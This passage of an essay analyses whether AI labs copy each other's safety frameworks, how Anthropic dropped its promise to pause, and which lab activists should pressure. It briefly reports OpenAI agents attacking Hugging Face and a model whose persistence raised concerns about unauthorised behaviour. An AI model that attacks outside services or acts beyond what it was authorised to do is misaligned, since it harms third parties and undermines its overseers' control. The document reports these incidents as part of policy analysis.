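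The marchers' demand may also face a legal obstacle. Elmore says she was told that Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive", and Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between labs would need government support. A lab that wanted to give the pledge might therefore refuse until officials said it was lawful. Activists who think Anthropic is the lab most likely to agree could test that belief by asking it to request permission publicly, which it could do without waiting for any other company.

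## Whether one AI lab's safety commitments spread to the others

The case for pressing the most willing lab first depends on other labs copying what it concedes. Safety frameworks are the best test so far, because Anthropic published the first one and its main Western rivals later wrote their own. No campaign forced Anthropic to publish its framework, so this history is better evidence about whether labs copy voluntary promises than about whether they copy promises won by activists.

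### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, in September 2023. For example, if a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a framework | 1 |
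| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework, and 16 companies promise at the Seoul summit to write one | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft | 17 |
| January 2026 | California's law requires the largest developers to publish one | 28 |

Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took longer than that suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with getting both labs to write frameworks. He sharply criticises Anthropic's later changes to its policy, so his agreement is better evidence than Anthropic's own claim.

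In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. With Anthropic, that makes 12, so at least four of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had apparently not written one.

### What the other labs copied

The other labs mainly copied the form of Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's levels worked similarly, with tests to show when a model was approaching one. Some companies also copied the filters Anthropic built to block help with biological weapons.

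The labs did not agree on which dangers to cover. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic never made cyberattacks a formal category and dropped its references to them in 2026. OpenAI slowed its research in August 2026 partly because of early evidence that a model might reach the cyber threshold. If OpenAI had closely copied Anthropic's policy, it would have had no such threshold.

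Other labs were also slow to copy the commitments that would expose their own decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead with those models. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

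The safety commitments that are easiest to meet spread furthest. A lab can write a framework and run tests without delaying anything, and Anthropic found that even the safeguards for its third level came at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments "currently not possible".

### Imitation, government pressure and law

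Some labs would probably have written frameworks without Anthropic's example. OpenAI announced its framework in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, about five weeks after Anthropic published its own. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* describes the statement as a report on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made that July, before Anthropic's policy existed. Google DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI published in the month of the next summit, in Paris, which the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline.

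The labs' frameworks appeared just before meetings with governments, and copying a competitor would not alone explain that timing. The simplest explanation is that governments largely determined when the labs published, while Anthropic influenced what they wrote. If an activist won a similar promise from one lab, the others would therefore probably not follow as quickly unless officials were also asking them to.

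Since then, legal duties have replaced some of this voluntary pressure. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had hoped for such laws from the start. They are the most durable form of spillover so far, because even companies that never cared about Anthropic's example must comply.

But the law made only part of the original promise binding. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). That document explains that the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A lab with two documents can weaken the voluntary one while still meeting its legal duties, so activists who want to know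 what a lab has promised need to read both.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

According to the wording quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels in the first version of Anthropic's policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

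On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it moved the most demanding security standards to its recommendations for the industry.

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

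Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its tests could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

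Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The same concern applies to any promise of this kind. According to the company's log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic judged on 10 February that its latest model had not passed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not ignore the danger, but the timing gives critics good reason to be suspicious.

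The new policy still contains promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
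- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

Anthropic's conditional commitments are weaker than they look, because "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This describes an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

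### What an unmatched promise is worth

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Its promise to pause therefore lapsed before Anthropic had to act on it. Activists usually worry that rivals will take the business that a conceding firm gives up, but here the expectation of falling behind was enough to end the promise.

Suppose activists value a promise to pause at 10 and a promise to publish test results at 4, provided the lab keeps them. The lab will keep the promise to publish 90 percent of the time, whatever its rivals do, so that promise has an expected value of 3.6. It will keep the promise to pause 90 percent of the time if its rivals make the same promise, but only 10 percent of the time if they don't. The promise to pause has the higher expected value only if the chance of rivals matching it is above about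 one in three. A lab that agrees readily can still be a poor target if it is unlikely to keep its promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. That is reasonable if the promise was already empty. But they point out that a pause promise gave Anthropic a reason not to go ahead, since breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic is unlikely to face the same reaction if it admits to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report while justifying a release. The old promise was therefore useful to outsiders even if Anthropic would probably have broken it.

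### Whether other labs loosened their promises

OpenAI had weakened parts of its framework ten months before Anthropic changed its own. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's update to the framework but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted by further training). OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had widened its own exception for rivals' actions six months earlier, so labs may copy each other's exceptions as readily as their promises.

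Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. OpenAI's record since then is mixed but does not support this fear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI tightened its precautions considerably the next month.

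OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its research, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the research being monitored. The company made these changes because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and its next model, Astra, might be dangerous in cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of this type of training.

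OpenAI therefore accepted a real delay without waiting for its rivals, six months after Anthropic had argued that a lab could not promise to do so. The two positions are compatible, since stopping for two weeks after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than promising to stop for as long as safety requires. But OpenAI's pause shows that a lab in a race can hold back somewhat even when its rivals don't, and that an accident can get a lab to act faster than another lab's example can.

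### Which lab led in 2026

Anthropic was ahead on most measures by the second half of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, investors valued it at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI, and its models topped most independent benchmarks. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. This suggests that it also led commercially, although profits and valuations measure sales only indirectly. OpenAI probably still had more users, because ChatGPT had long been the most popular chatbot.

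If Anthropic is also the lab most likely to concede, it is the right target under both the responsive-first and leader-first strategies, as Home Depot was. Pressing Anthropic would then appeal even to an activist who doubted that small concessions spread to other labs, because Anthropic's own conduct matters a great deal.

A halt by the leading lab would also slow AI progress more than a halt by a rival. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of the next lab and stops alone. The world's most capable model would stay the same for four months, until the second lab caught up, and the frontier would then advance as before, but four months late. If the second lab stopped instead, the frontier would not slow at all. A halt by the leader therefore delays the frontier by roughly the length of its lead, less if its researchers and customers move to rivals, and more if those rivals were relying on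 its example to advance. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which is a reason to think the delay could exceed four months.

Anthropic's strongest remaining promise to delay applies only while it is clearly ahead. Activists could ask it to say publicly whether it thinks it is, and what evidence would settle the question. Answering would take little effort and would make the promise easier to check.

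### Which labs respond to pressure

Anthropic's reputation for caution is poor evidence that it yields to outside pressure. In 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the business. When the White House raised a security flaw, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and export controls then forced two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. It was also the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, against restricting models that anyone can download. Axios attributes both its isolation and its success partly to its "refusal to bend". Such a company may adopt a safeguard because it agrees with it, but pressure to do something it rejects could achieve very little.

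OpenAI changed course more often. It sought new terms from the Pentagon after a public outcry, and it accepted conditions from two attorneys general to restructure. In September it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

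None of this proves that OpenAI is more responsive to campaigners than Anthropic is. OpenAI changed course because of officials, employees and an alarming accident, and it answered activists with subpoenas. But there is also no good reason to think that Anthropic changes its mind more readily when pressed. People usually rank Anthropic first and OpenAI well behind because they confuse this readiness with how much a lab cares about safety.

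The July petition for tools to slow AI is further evidence of this. In 2025 Trazzi had defended Reichstadter's choice of Anthropic partly because its staff cared about safety. But employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the petition too, so by then campaigners could find sympathetic staff at Anthropic's rivals. They could not assume that the companies would take the same position as their staff. Anthropic backed the petition as a company, Axios reported, but at Meta the chief scientist signed while Mark Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown.

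Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards gives campaigners a reason to start with another lab. If they persuaded OpenAI to adopt a new form of monitoring, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost was similar. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to make the same promise, which suggests that few had. Judging by these written commitments, a safeguard is more likely to spread from a rival to Anthropic than the other way round, which is the opposite of what campaigners assume when they target the most responsive firm first.

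### Four demands compared

How much of this matters depends on the demand, since rivals can undo some concessions much more easily than others.

| Demand on one lab | How rivals could undo it | Best lab to press first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hardly at all, unless the information helps them compete | Any lab likely to agree |
| Support for a law | By lobbying against it | A lab whose opposition is blocking it |
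| Conditional pause pledge | By refusing to join, so that it never takes effect | The least willing lab, unless others would follow a willing one |
| Unilateral halt | By carrying on and taking its customers and staff | The leader, if any |

Disclosure is the commitment best suited to targeting the most responsive lab first, because the public keeps the information whatever other labs do. It also spread quickly in late 2026. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of its research AI was doing, how well it oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power. In November OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own pretraining loss graph in *Measuring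 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Labs rarely release such data, so this is good evidence that disclosure spread from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Competition still limits what a lab will reveal. That autumn Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Activists will probably get further by asking labs to give trusted evaluators access than by asking them to publish everything. Amodei committed Anthropic to such access in September, and notes that a later White House accord advocated similar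 steps across the industry.

A law is harder for rivals to undo, because they must obey it wherever it applies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for four Californian bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI endorsed some of these only after the legislature had passed all four, so its support came too late to affect the vote. Campaigners would gain more by winning over a reluctant lab while legislators are still undecided, even if a friendlier lab would agree sooner. Legislators already expect Anthropic to favour regulation, so another endorsement from it would probably change fewer votes.

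A conditional pause pledge takes effect only once everyone has joined, so rivals have nothing to undo before then. OpenAI has since proposed something easier to build on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants labs to agree on a series of capability limits and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. Like Anthropic in February, OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone loses ground. The proposal does not yet define the first limit or how a lab would pass the check. Activists could press every lab to fill in those details, and progress on them would be useful even if one lab refused to sign.

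Rivals can undo a unilateral halt more completely than anything else a campaign might win from one lab. Reichstadter demanded such a halt from Anthropic, the lab that had most publicly promised to pause. Within six months, Anthropic had withdrawn even its conditional promise to pause, citing its competitors. Campaigners who still want a single lab to halt need to explain why it would stay halted once the next lab caught up.
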